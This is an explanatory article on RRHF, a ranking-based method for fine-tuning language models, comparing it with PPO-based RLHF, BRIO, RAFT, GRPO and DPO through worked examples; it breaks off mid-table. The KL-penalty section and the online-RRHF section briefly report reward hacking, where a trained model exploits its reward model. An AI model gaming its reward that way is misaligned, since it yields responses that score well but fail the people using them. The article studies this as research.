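# RRHF: training language models by ranking their responses

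## What problem was RRHF meant to solve?

RRHF, short for Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, is a method for fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further once it can already predict text. It takes several responses to the same prompt, ranks them by an outside score, and adjusts the model to make the better responses more probable. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) offered it as a simpler replacement for the hardest step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited for much of ChatGPT's success. Zheng Yuan, Hongyi Yuan, Chuanqi Tan, Wei Wang, Songfang Huang and Fei Huang worked at Alibaba DAMO Academy, the Chinese technology company's research institute, and at Tsinghua University. They released *RRHF* as a preprint in April 2023 and presented it as a poster at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

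### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

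Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this product to treat a language model as a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are responses.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.16, the product of the three. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the product for two hundred tokens at 0.5 each is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Logarithms avoid this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The three-token response gets −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.22 = −1.83, and the two-hundred-token one gets −139. Responses keep the same order, since a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. Training also becomes easier, because each token adds a separate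 term to the total.

Total log probability puts longer responses at a disadvantage, though. No probability exceeds 1, so no log probability exceeds 0, and an extra token can never raise the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, while a hundred tokens at 0.9 each total −10.5, so the longer response has the lower total even though each of its tokens was far more probable. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) also points out that models tend to underestimate how likely longer sentences are. The usual correction divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives −0.69 for the short response and −0.11 for the long one, so the long one now ranks higher. This average log probability per token is the model score that RRHF compares across responses.

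A language model's score for a response doesn't measure whether the response is good. A model trained only on internet text gives high probability to whatever usually follows on a web page, which may not be a helpful answer.

### RLHF in three steps

RRHF was meant to simplify the version of RLHF described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. That version starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. SFT makes each token of the given response more probable, but its training data includes no bad responses marked as bad.

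The second step collects comparisons. Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A is a set of instructions: blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water, wash it with detergent. Response B is a remark that wine stains are a common nuisance. A contractor marks A as the better one. From many such judgements OpenAI trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next token. A standard formula turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers A:

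P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If the person chose A and the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.2, the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two rewards swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it, and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

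Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons rather than scores because people could not make fine distinctions consistently when asked for absolute numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Comparisons are also easy to gather in bulk. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so one prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. However, the judgements are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. Later training therefore optimises an imperfect measure of what people want.

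The third step, which RRHF was designed to replace, is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### What PPO keeps in memory

Standard PPO for language models uses four networks, including the policy and the reward model. The policy is the model being trained, and it generates the responses. The reward model assigns a reward to each finished response.

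A reward is hard to interpret alone because some prompts are easier than others. A reward of 1.2 might be excellent for a difficult question and mediocre for a simple one. PPO therefore needs an estimate of the expected reward, which comes from the third network, the value model. This is typically another copy of the language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and at each token it predicts the reward still to come. If it predicted 0.8 and the response earned 1.2, the difference, called the "advantage", would be +0.4, and PPO would make those tokens more probable. If it predicted 1.5, the advantage would be −0.3, and PPO would make them less probable. The value model learns its predictions from the same responses, so PPO trains two networks at once.

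PPO also stops updating on a token once the token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set fraction since the policy generated the response. Yuan and colleagues set this fraction to 20% in their PPO runs.

The fourth network is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It serves to compute a charge, which PPO subtracts from the reward:

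adjusted reward = reward − β × log( P under the policy / P under the reference model )

Suppose a response is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the response's reward falls by 0.23. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm in this formula equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty.

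The penalty exists because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it was trained on. If the policy's output becomes very different from that text, it can produce responses that get high rewards but read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write text with positive sentiment, letting it drift further from its starting point raised the reward but made the writing less natural. They also used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and, in experiments where people judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

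### The complaint against PPO, and a simpler alternative

The RRHF paper calls PPO "powerful but complex" and criticizes its complexity. PPO has many hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher must choose before training, such as how cautiously to update the model, how to design the reward and how to estimate the advantage. It also has to hold the policy, value, reward and reference models in memory together, which strains the hardware and requires elaborate training software as models grow.

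Researchers promoting a new method have an incentive to make the old one look bad, but other sources support both complaints about PPO. On memory, the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, lists the same four models and adds that PPO needs fresh responses from the policy throughout training. OpenAI's early papers support the complaint about settings. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted very different distances from the starting model, and for some experiments they added a controller that adjusted β during training. The InstructGPT team found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value model, and used one with 6 billion.

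These were engineering problems for a large company, but they were harder for the groups building open models in early 2023, many of which stopped after SFT. Lambert recalls a widespread belief at the time that instruction tuning was enough, and notes that open groups could not afford preference data at $100,000 to $1 million. RRHF does not by itself lower the price of human judgements, but a method that ran on roughly the same equipment as SFT would remove the engineering obstacle.

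Best-of-n sampling already offered a way to use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is easy to set up because the language model isn't trained further, but it takes a lot of computation every time someone uses the model. With n at 16, each answer requires sixteen generations and sixteen scorings, and fifteen of the responses are discarded. PPO does its extra computation during training, so the model then needs only one generation per answer. Yuan and colleagues wanted a method as simple as best-of-n that also needed only one generation per answer, which meant comparing the n responses during training.

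### Ranking in text summarisation

The method for doing this came from research on summarising news articles. A summariser usually learns from one human-written reference summary per article, and it is trained to make that summary as probable as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, pointed out that a model that met this goal perfectly would give zero probability to every other summary, good or bad, and that the goal does not specify which of two imperfect summaries should be more probable.

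One test used BART, a widely used summariser, to generate candidate summaries of news articles. The best and worst candidates for each article were picked by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

BRIO addressed this by training the model on the ranking itself. The summariser produces several candidates, ROUGE ranks them, and a loss penalises the model whenever a worse candidate's length-adjusted log probability comes too close to a better one's or exceeds it. After this training, the model ordered the pairs correctly 79.6% of the time. It could both write and judge summaries, but only if training also kept the ordinary imitation loss, since a model trained on ranking alone could still judge summaries but no longer write them. With the two losses suitably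 balanced, the ROUGE-1 score of its summaries on the CNN/DailyMail news collection rose from 44.3 to 47.8. This gain calls for some caution because ROUGE was used both to rank the training candidates and to grade the final summaries.

Later in 2022, Zhao and colleagues at Google addressed the same problem without that circularity. Their method, sequence likelihood calibration, ranked candidates by how closely the model's internal representation of each one matched its representation of the reference, and they kept ROUGE for grading. Part of their motivation was that searching through more candidates for the most probable output eventually makes a text generator's output worse, which should not happen if more probable outputs were better.

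They also compared several losses on four summarisation datasets. The simplest, which requires only that the better of two candidates be more probable than the worse by a fixed margin, improved the average ROUGE score by 4.3% over ordinary fine-tuning. BRIO's loss, which requires a wider margin the further apart two candidates are in the ranking, improved it by 3.5%, as did a loss that maximised the expected similarity directly. The differences are small, but they gave no sign that using a simple ranking hurt performance. The procedure also took less computation than reinforcement learning, because the model generated its candidates once, before the extra training began, whereas reinforcement learning has to keep generating new ones as the model changes.

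Both methods needed a reference summary to rank against, but an open-ended request to a chatbot seldom has a single right answer to use as a reference. Yuan and colleagues, who credit both papers, replaced the reference with a reward from people, a reward model or another language model such as ChatGPT. They also dropped the restriction to the model's own candidates, so the ranking could include responses from a human expert or a stronger model.

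## How does RRHF turn a ranking into training?

RRHF works on groups of responses, each group written for the same prompt. The number of responses in a group, k, was six in the main experiments of Yuan and colleagues and five when they trained a chatbot called Wombat. For every prompt the method goes through the same steps:

1. Collect k responses. They can come from the model itself, from another model or from a person.
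2. Give each response i a reward, rᵢ.
3. Compute each response's model score, pᵢ, its average log probability per token under the model being trained:

   pᵢ = Σ log P(token t of response i | prompt, earlier tokens) / number of tokens in response i

4. Compare the responses in pairs. Whenever the worse response has the higher model score, add the difference to the ranking loss:

   ranking loss = Σ max(0, pᵢ − pⱼ), over all pairs with rᵢ < rⱼ

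5. Take the response with the highest reward and compute the SFT loss on it:

   SFT loss = −Σ log P(token t of the best response | prompt, earlier tokens)

6. Add the two losses and change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total:

   total loss = ranking loss + SFT loss

The expression max(0, …) means the larger of zero and the difference, so a pair that the model already orders correctly adds nothing.

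Collecting and scoring responses can finish before training starts. The authors released their code on GitHub as GanjinZero, and its guide, *Wombat* (GanjinZero, 2023), separates the work this way. One set of scripts draws responses from the starting model and scores them, along with the two responses already in the dataset for each prompt. Another script trains on the saved results. The authors also published their scored responses, so anyone repeating the experiment could skip to training.

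The rewards stay fixed during training, while the model scores change with every update and must be recomputed. The ranking loss uses all k model scores at once, so the responses to a prompt go through the model together. Yuan and colleagues put one prompt on each GPU at a time, combined 64 prompts into each update and went through the dataset three times.

### A worked example

The earlier request about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt now has four responses. Response A gives instructions to blot, soak and wash. Response B says that wine stains are a common nuisance. Response C recommends ironing the shirt dry, which sets the stain, and response D describes the history of vineyards. A reward model scores them 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −1.5, so the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C, D.

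The model being trained has a different order. Its scores for the four are −1.4, −1.0, −1.2 and −1.6, which makes the remark about nuisances the most probable per token and the useful instructions only third. Four responses make six pairs:

| Better response | Worse response | Worse score minus better score | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A | C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A | D | −0.2 | 0 |
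| B | C | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | D | −0.6 | 0 |
| C | D | −0.4 | 0 |

The ranking loss is 0.6, and all of it comes from the two pairs in which a worse response outscores A. Written out, those two pairs give

ranking loss = (p_B − p_A) + (p_C − p_A) = p_B + p_C − 2p_A

Training uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. In this formula, raising A's score by a small amount lowers the loss by twice that amount, while lowering B's or C's score by a small amount lowers the loss by the same amount. An update therefore pushes A's score up twice as strongly as it pushes each of the other two down.

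D is the worst of the four responses, but it does not appear in the formula because its score is already below the others. RRHF's ranking loss penalises a response only when it scores higher than a better one, however bad the response is. D's probability may still change during training, since the probabilities of all four responses depend on the same parameters.

More generally, the downward push on a response equals the number of better responses it outscores minus the number of worse responses that outscore it. These counts can cancel. If a model ranked three responses in the reverse of the right order, the ranking loss would push the best up by 2 and the worst down by 2, and give the middle one no net push.

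The push also doesn't depend on the size of the violation. B outscores A by 0.4 and C outscores A by 0.2, but both pairs produce the same push. A larger violation just takes more updates to remove. The table below follows the example through three updates, each moving a score by 0.05 times the push on it. Unlike real training, it lets the scores move independently and leaves out the SFT loss.

| | A | B | C | D | Ranking loss |
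|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.40 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −1.60 | 0.60 |
| After update 1 | −1.30 | −1.05 | −1.25 | −1.60 | 0.30 |
| After update 2 | −1.20 | −1.10 | −1.30 | −1.60 | 0.10 |
| After update 3 | −1.15 | −1.15 | −1.30 | −1.60 | 0 |

The second update brings A above C, so the third only has to correct B. After the third, A and B have equal model scores, and the ranking loss is zero because it doesn't require A to score higher than B.

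### Only the order counts

The calculation used only the order of the four rewards. If the reward model had given 100, 3, 2 and −50 instead, the ranking loss and its gradient would have been the same.

RRHF only compares responses to the same prompt. This suits reward models, whose scores have no meaning on their own and, as Yuan and colleagues point out, are not comparable across prompts. RRHF therefore needs no value model to adjust for some prompts being harder than others.

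RRHF ignores how much better one response is than another. Under the standard formula for turning rewards into preferences, a reward gap of 0.1 means only a 52% chance that a person would prefer the higher-reward response, while a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. RRHF treats both rankings as equally certain, so if the reward model misranks a close pair, the loss favors the worse response as strongly as if the gap were large.

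Tied rewards give no ranking signal, since the ranking loss includes only pairs in which one reward is strictly lower. Ties are rare when a reward model produces a long decimal, but they are likely with coarser scores. For Wombat, ChatGPT rated each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the reward was the sum of the four ratings. This sum can take only 17 values, so two decent responses could easily tie. If they tied for first place, one of them would still have to serve as the target for the SFT loss, although the rewards gave no reason to choose it over the other.

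### Why RRHF still imitates the best response

The ranking loss is not enough on its own, because a model that writes random tokens can still minimize it. If a model gives each of 32,000 possible tokens the same probability at every step, every response has a model score of −10.4, whatever its length. No response then outscores a better one, so the ranking loss is zero.

A less extreme failure is also possible. In the wine example, training could remove both violations by lowering B and C to just under −1.4 while leaving A unchanged. The order would be right, but the model would be no more likely to give the instructions than before. The SFT loss prevents this by directly raising the probability of every token of A.

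RRHF took this combination of a ranking loss and a token-by-token loss from BRIO, a summarisation method. When BRIO's model was trained on the ranking loss alone, it could no longer write summaries. Liu and colleagues explain that the ranking loss scores a text only as a whole, whereas a model writes one token at a time and each token must be accurate. They say the token-by-token loss keeps the probability balanced across the text.

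However, BRIO always trains the model to imitate the human-written reference summary, while RRHF trains it to imitate whichever of the k responses has the highest reward, which may be one the model wrote itself. If all k responses are poor, RRHF trains the model to reproduce the least poor of them, so its results depend heavily on where the responses come from.

Once the model ranks the k responses correctly, the ranking loss is zero and only the SFT loss remains. The SFT loss never quite reaches zero, because that would require a probability of 1 for every token in the best response, so the model keeps learning to imitate that response. If the SFT updates disturb the order, the ranking loss becomes positive again.

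Ordinary SFT is a special case of RRHF with only one response (k = 1). The reward has no effect because there are no pairs to compare, which makes the ranking loss always zero, and the only response is automatically the best one. Yuan and colleagues describe SFT as a degenerate version of their method with a single, fixed source of responses.

### The balance between the two losses

The total loss gives both parts a weight of 1, but they are not equally strong. The ranking loss uses averages over tokens, while the SFT loss, as written in the paper, is a sum over tokens. If response A is 20 tokens long with an average log probability of −1.4 per token, its SFT loss is 20 × 1.4 = 28, while the ranking loss is 0.6. At 100 tokens and the same average, the SFT loss would be 140 and the ranking loss would still be 0.6.

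These totals exaggerate the imbalance, because training depends on the gradients of the losses, not their sizes. The SFT loss pushes up the log probability of each token in A with a strength of 1. The ranking loss pushes up A's average log probability with a strength of 2, which is 2/20, or 0.1, per token. So on A, the best response, imitation is ten times as strong as ranking, not forty-seven times. Only the ranking loss acts on B and C, because the SFT loss doesn't include them.

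If a program averaged the SFT loss over tokens instead of summing it, the loss would be 1.4 and its push on each of A's tokens would be 1/20, or 0.05, half that of the ranking loss. Each response that wrongly outscored A would then add a push equal to that of the SFT loss, whatever A's length. Anyone who implements RRHF has to choose between the sum and the average, since "SFT loss plus ranking loss" describes both. Summing makes RRHF behave more like plain SFT when responses are long, while averaging makes the balance between the two losses depend only on how many responses are out of order.

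Dividing by length keeps long responses from losing simply because they are long, but it also makes the ranking loss push harder on each token of a short response. If B is 10 tokens long, each token receives a downward push of 0.1, compared with 0.01 if B were 100 tokens long.

### What RRHF left out of BRIO's loss

RRHF's ranking loss is a simplified form of BRIO's. Liu and colleagues required a better summary to outscore a worse one by a margin, a minimum lead that grew with the distance between them in the ranking:

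margin = (difference in rank) × λ

With λ at 0.1, neighbours in the ranking have to be at least 0.1 apart, and the best and worst of four have to be at least 0.3 apart. In the wine example, A now has to lead B by 0.1, C by 0.2 and D by 0.3. Its actual lead over D is only 0.2, so D now gets a push down too, and the push on A rises to 3. The loss rises from 0.6 to 1.0, with 0.5 coming from B, 0.4 from C and 0.1 from D. Training could also no longer stop with A and B level, as it did in the table.

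Yuan and colleagues gave two reasons for dropping the margin. The first was that λ takes a long time to tune. Liu and colleagues had searched between 0.00001 and 1, and settled on 0.001 for two of their datasets and 0.1 for the third. The second was that differences in rank meant little in Yuan and colleagues' setting. They did not elaborate, but the wine example suggests a possible reason. A and D are three places apart only because B and C are in the group. Without those two, the required lead would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, although neither A nor D had changed. Two neighbours also get the same margin whether their rewards differ by 0.1 or by 5.

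RRHF reports good results without margins, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model trained with and without them. Several later methods brought a margin back.

Yuan and colleagues also dropped the large weight that BRIO puts on the ranking loss. Liu and colleagues had tested a range of weights on the CNN/DailyMail news collection. The ROUGE-1 score was 46.0 with a weight of 1 and 47.2 with 10. It peaked at 100, the weight they used on all three of their datasets, and fell to 46.8 with 1,000. Yuan and colleagues tried 10 and 100 and report, without giving figures, that both did worse on their task than a weight of 1.

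The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the methods scale model scores differently. RRHF divides a response's total log probability by its length. BRIO divides it by the length raised to a power, which Liu and colleagues set to 2 for CNN/DailyMail and a set of *New York Times* articles, and to 0.6 for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries.

Suppose two summaries have 60 tokens each, one with an average log probability of −1.0 per token and the other with −1.2. On RRHF's scale they differ by 0.2. In BRIO's CNN/DailyMail setting, where the length is raised to the power of 2, they differ by only 0.0033, or 0.33 after applying the weight of 100. That weight therefore has roughly the same effect as a weight between 1 and 2 in RRHF. This equivalence does not hold on XSum, where BRIO's scale increases the difference. For summaries of 30 tokens with the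 same two averages, the difference is 0.78 before weighting and 78 after it. BRIO also compares 16 candidates per article, which makes 120 pairs, whereas RRHF's six responses make 15.

The difference in scale also weakens the argument about tuning. BRIO needed a margin a hundred times larger on XSum than on the other two datasets, but its model scores were also spread much more widely on XSum. RRHF always divides by the plain length, so a single margin might have worked for more than one dataset.

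### Removing the ranking loss

If most of the benefit came from imitating high-reward responses, RRHF would be an elaborate form of SFT on best-of-n responses. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training the same model with and without the ranking loss. They started from Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from a dataset of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Each prompt had six responses, four from Alpaca and two from the dataset, and a public reward model scored them.

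| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before this training | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| SFT loss only | −1.14 | 14.74 |
| SFT loss and ranking loss | −1.03 | 14.37 |

Perplexity hardly changed. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2, and a lower figure suggests more fluent text. The average reward rose by 0.15 with the full loss, but by only 0.04 when the model just imitated the best of the six responses. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the ranking loss, even though the SFT loss as printed pushes harder on the best response.

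The gap of 0.11 between the two trained models is small, but it is much larger than the effect of changing how Alpaca's four responses were generated. The main setting kept both losses and used a method that makes the responses more varied. Its average reward was −1.02, which is 0.01 away from the −1.03 in the table.

The training curves from that main setting agree with this result. As the losses fell, the average reward rose, and both levelled off during the third pass through the data. Yuan and colleagues suggest that researchers could track the loss during training to estimate how the reward is changing, without scoring new responses at every stage.

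Both results come from one starting model and one dataset, and the same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the final ones. The results show that the ranking loss helps a model produce responses that this reward model scores highly. People might not see the same improvement, because the reward model matched the human choices in its own test data only 68% of the time.

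## Does RRHF do without a reward model, and how complex is it?

RRHF needs a ranking of the responses to each prompt. Yuan and colleagues used a reward model to get that ranking in their main experiments, but the method works with anything that can rank the responses.

### Where the ranking comes from

People are the most direct source of rankings, but Anthropic's dialogue dataset records a human choice for only one of the fifteen pairs among the six responses. Yuan and colleagues scored all six with a public reward model trained on the same human choices, which let them train RRHF and PPO against the same reward. They call the extension to human scores "trivial". The code would be easy to change, but people would have to rank about 77,000 sets of six responses for each pass through the data, which took about 1,200 updates of 64 prompts.

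A general-purpose chatbot can also rank the responses, as ChatGPT did for Wombat. Its ratings yielded usable scores for about 46,000 of 52,000 prompts. This required no reward model training, but ChatGPT served as the reward model, and it had written two of the five responses it graded for each prompt.

RRHF can use program tests to rank responses without a neural network. *PerfRL* (Duan, Kanakaris and colleagues, 2023) used RRHF to train a small model to make programs run faster, and ranked the candidate programs by compiling them, running them against their tests and timing them.

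RRHF therefore replaces only PPO. It still requires training a reward model unless people, an existing chatbot or a set of tests can rank the responses. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey that RRHF can drop the reward model when human annotators supply the rankings.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) classes RRHF as "reward-free", along with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The label fits RRHF's training loop, which uses only the order of the responses, but not the data preparation in the main RRHF experiments, where a reward model scored every response.

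### How many models training loads

When the responses are scored in advance, RRHF loads only the model being trained. If that model generates new responses during training, RRHF also needs a reward model to score them. The abstract of the RRHF paper gives the number of models loaded as "1 to 2".

Yuan and colleagues tried this online version and found that the model learned to exploit the reward model. A KL penalty largely fixed the problem, but it required a third network (the reference model) and a coefficient to tune, which they describe as "contrary to our original intention". RRHF thus needs one network offline, two online, and three online with the KL penalty.

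The RRHF paper argues that offline training can leave out the reference model because the responses were all collected before training, whereas PPO keeps sampling from a model that is changing. A penalty on the reward would have little effect, since the responses and their ranking are already fixed. But the model's output can still drift during training, and offline RRHF has no term that measures how far.

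### The trained model as a judge

RRHF trains a model to give better responses higher scores, so the RRHF paper suggests that the finished model can double as a reward model. The paper tests this on pairs from the dialogue dataset, counting how often each model gave the higher score to the response that people preferred.

| Model used as judge | Agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.09% |
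| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| The reward model that RRHF learned from | 68.49% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaMA and Alpaca were slightly more likely to assign the higher probability to the response that people had rejected. RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy by more than 16 points, to nearly two thirds of the way from chance to the reward model's accuracy. The RRHF-trained model could hardly have done much better than the reward model, since it learned from the reward model's rankings and not from the human choices.

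PPO's training adjusts the probabilities of responses that the model has just generated and doesn't compare two responses from elsewhere, so its low figure doesn't mean that PPO failed. RRHF's training did include such comparisons, because the six responses to each training prompt included the dataset's preferred and rejected ones. The test used new pairs of the same kind, so 61.75% may overestimate how well the RRHF model would judge responses from an unfamiliar source.

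Yuan and colleagues also write that if people supply the rankings, "we are exactly training a reward model", which overstates the similarity. A standard reward model has a separate output that can take any value, and its loss trains it to estimate how likely people are to prefer one response to another. An RRHF model's score is an average log probability that the model also uses to write text, and the ranking loss falls to zero once the order is right, however small the gap. The score can be used to pick the best of several responses, but the gap between two scores doesn't give the probability that people would prefer one to the other.

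### Is it reinforcement learning?

Most reinforcement learning methods used on language models are policy-gradient methods. The model generates a response, and training changes the response's log probability in proportion to its reward or advantage. The process then repeats with new responses. RRHF's usual form doesn't use a policy gradient or sample responses during training.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) distinguishes online reinforcement learning from DPO and similar methods by the source of their data. Online reinforcement learning uses feedback on the model's own new responses, while DPO and similar methods use a fixed dataset collected beforehand. By this definition, ordinary RRHF belongs with DPO. The online version of RRHF gets its data in a way that is closer to reinforcement learning, but its loss is the same.

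Researchers classify RRHF in different ways. Yuan and colleagues present it as an extension of SFT and of reward-model training. Wang and colleagues classify it as an offline method that learns from lists of responses, while Xu and colleagues count it as reward-free RLHF. Duan and colleagues call it "a lightweight RL framework", which partly fits their own use of it, because they generate new candidate programs at each training step.

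*Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Wang, Zhangzeng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of code-writing models, also treats RRHF as reinforcement learning. It wrongly expands the acronym, once as "Ranking Reinforcement from Human Feedback" and once as "Reinforcement Learning from Human Reverse Feedback". The real name doesn't contain the word "reinforcement".

In their survey, Wang and colleagues write each method's update as the gradient of a token's log probability multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, and it is the reward in REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. RRHF also fits this formula, with a coefficient that depends on how many ordering mistakes involve the response. But so does ordinary pretraining on internet text, with a coefficient of 1, so fitting the formula doesn't make a method reinforcement learning. "Offline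 preference optimisation on ranked lists" is clumsy, but it describes ordinary RRHF more accurately than "reinforcement learning algorithm" does.

### Where "medium complexity" comes from

The description of RRHF as an algorithm of medium complexity dates from the first version of the PerfRL paper, *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models for Code Optimization* (December 2023). The paper describes code optimisation from three perspectives: the size of the language model, the complexity of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and how closely the dataset matches the task. Its own system uses a medium-sized model, a specialised dataset and "the RRHF RL algorithm that has a medium complexity".

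The paper doesn't define a measure of complexity, and it gives no count of networks, settings, memory or hours that would put RRHF in the middle of a scale. The caption of the accompanying diagram calls the axis "tuning efficiency" instead of complexity, which is confusing because the two would normally run in opposite directions, since a more complex algorithm is usually harder to tune. The caption also gives the third axis as the model's "inference ability", while the text gives it as the relevance of the dataset.

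The same version of the paper calls RRHF "lightweight" a few pages later. The revised version keeps "lightweight" but drops the diagram and the "medium complexity" label. It also describes the language model, a version of CodeT5 with 60 million parameters, as small instead of medium-sized. The most charitable reading of the original label is that RRHF takes more work than SFT and less than PPO. Checking that reading means looking at two other methods that also work with several responses to one prompt.

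### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, published their method in the same month as RRHF. RAFT, short for Reward rAnked FineTuning, repeats three steps:

1. The current model generates K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores them, and only the best response to each prompt is kept.
3. The model trains on the kept responses with the ordinary SFT loss, and the next round starts from the improved model.

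Because these steps are separate, the computer can load one network at a time. RAFT has no ranking loss, so the rejected responses have no effect on the update.

Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same Anthropic dialogues, with 2,048 prompts per round. Training took 5 hours with K at 8 and about 7 hours with K at 32, on eight GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Their fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours. RAFT with K at 32 raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, while two PPO runs reached 2.08 and 2.16. However, RAFT trained the whole model, while PPO trained only a small set of added parameters because it otherwise ran out of memory. That is a real disadvantage of PPO for anyone with eight such GPUs, but the comparison doesn't show how PPO would have done with more memory.

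Dong and colleagues say that RRHF collects responses from many sources and fine-tunes on the high-reward ones. This description omits the ranking loss, which Yuan and colleagues reply is necessary, citing their test without it. But that test used one fixed set of responses, while RAFT generates a new set in each of 10 to 18 rounds, and the best of K responses improves as the model does. The result therefore shows that the ranking loss helps when responses are sampled only once, but it provides little evidence about RAFT as Dong and colleagues ran it.

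Even with its repeated rounds, RAFT also generates fewer responses than RRHF when K is 8. It generates roughly 250,000 to 295,000 over 15 to 18 rounds, while RRHF generates four for each of 77,000 prompts, or about 308,000. When K is 32, RAFT generates more than twice as many as RRHF.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training models to solve mathematical problems. GRPO keeps most of PPO but removes the value model. The paper removes it because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train, since it has to predict the reward at every token when the reward model normally scores only the finished response.

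GRPO estimates the expected reward from other responses to the same question. The current model generates a group of responses, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments, and each one receives a reward. The advantage of a response is how far its reward lies from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards and lowers that of responses with below-average rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each change, but adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

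Both GRPO and RRHF avoid a value model by comparing several responses to the same prompt, but they use the comparison differently, as the wine-stain example shows. Its four rewards average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.97.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | Push from RRHF's ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: useful instructions | 1.2 | +1.34 | +2 |
| B: remark about nuisances | 0.2 | +0.31 | −1 |
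| C: iron the shirt dry | −0.3 | −0.21 | −1 |
| D: history of vineyards | −1.5 | −1.44 | 0 |

GRPO makes B more probable because its reward is above average, while RRHF makes B less probable because the model currently scores it above A. GRPO pushes D down the most, but RRHF doesn't push it down at all because the model already gives it the lowest score. RRHF's push depends on which responses the model currently misranks, whereas GRPO's advantage depends only on the rewards.

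The size of the rewards also matters in GRPO. With the rewards of 100, 3, 2 and −50 that left RRHF's ranking loss unchanged, the group average would rise to 13.75 and B's advantage would fall to −0.20, so GRPO would make B less likely.

The methods differ again when all responses earn the same reward. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, if every response in a GRPO group solves the problem, or none does, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the model. RRHF still applies its SFT loss, so if every response is wrong, the model learns to reproduce a wrong answer.

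### Testing the label

The table compares the methods on four things that make training harder to run. It leaves out settings that SFT already has, such as the learning rate, and lists only the additional ones a researcher must choose.

| Method | Networks loaded at once in training | New responses during training | Extra settings | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | No | None | 1 |
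| RAFT | 1 | Yes, in rounds | K, sampling temperature, prompts per round; KL penalty optional | 8 to 32, of which 1 is kept |
| DPO | 2 (policy, reference) | No | Strength of the tie to the reference model | 2 |
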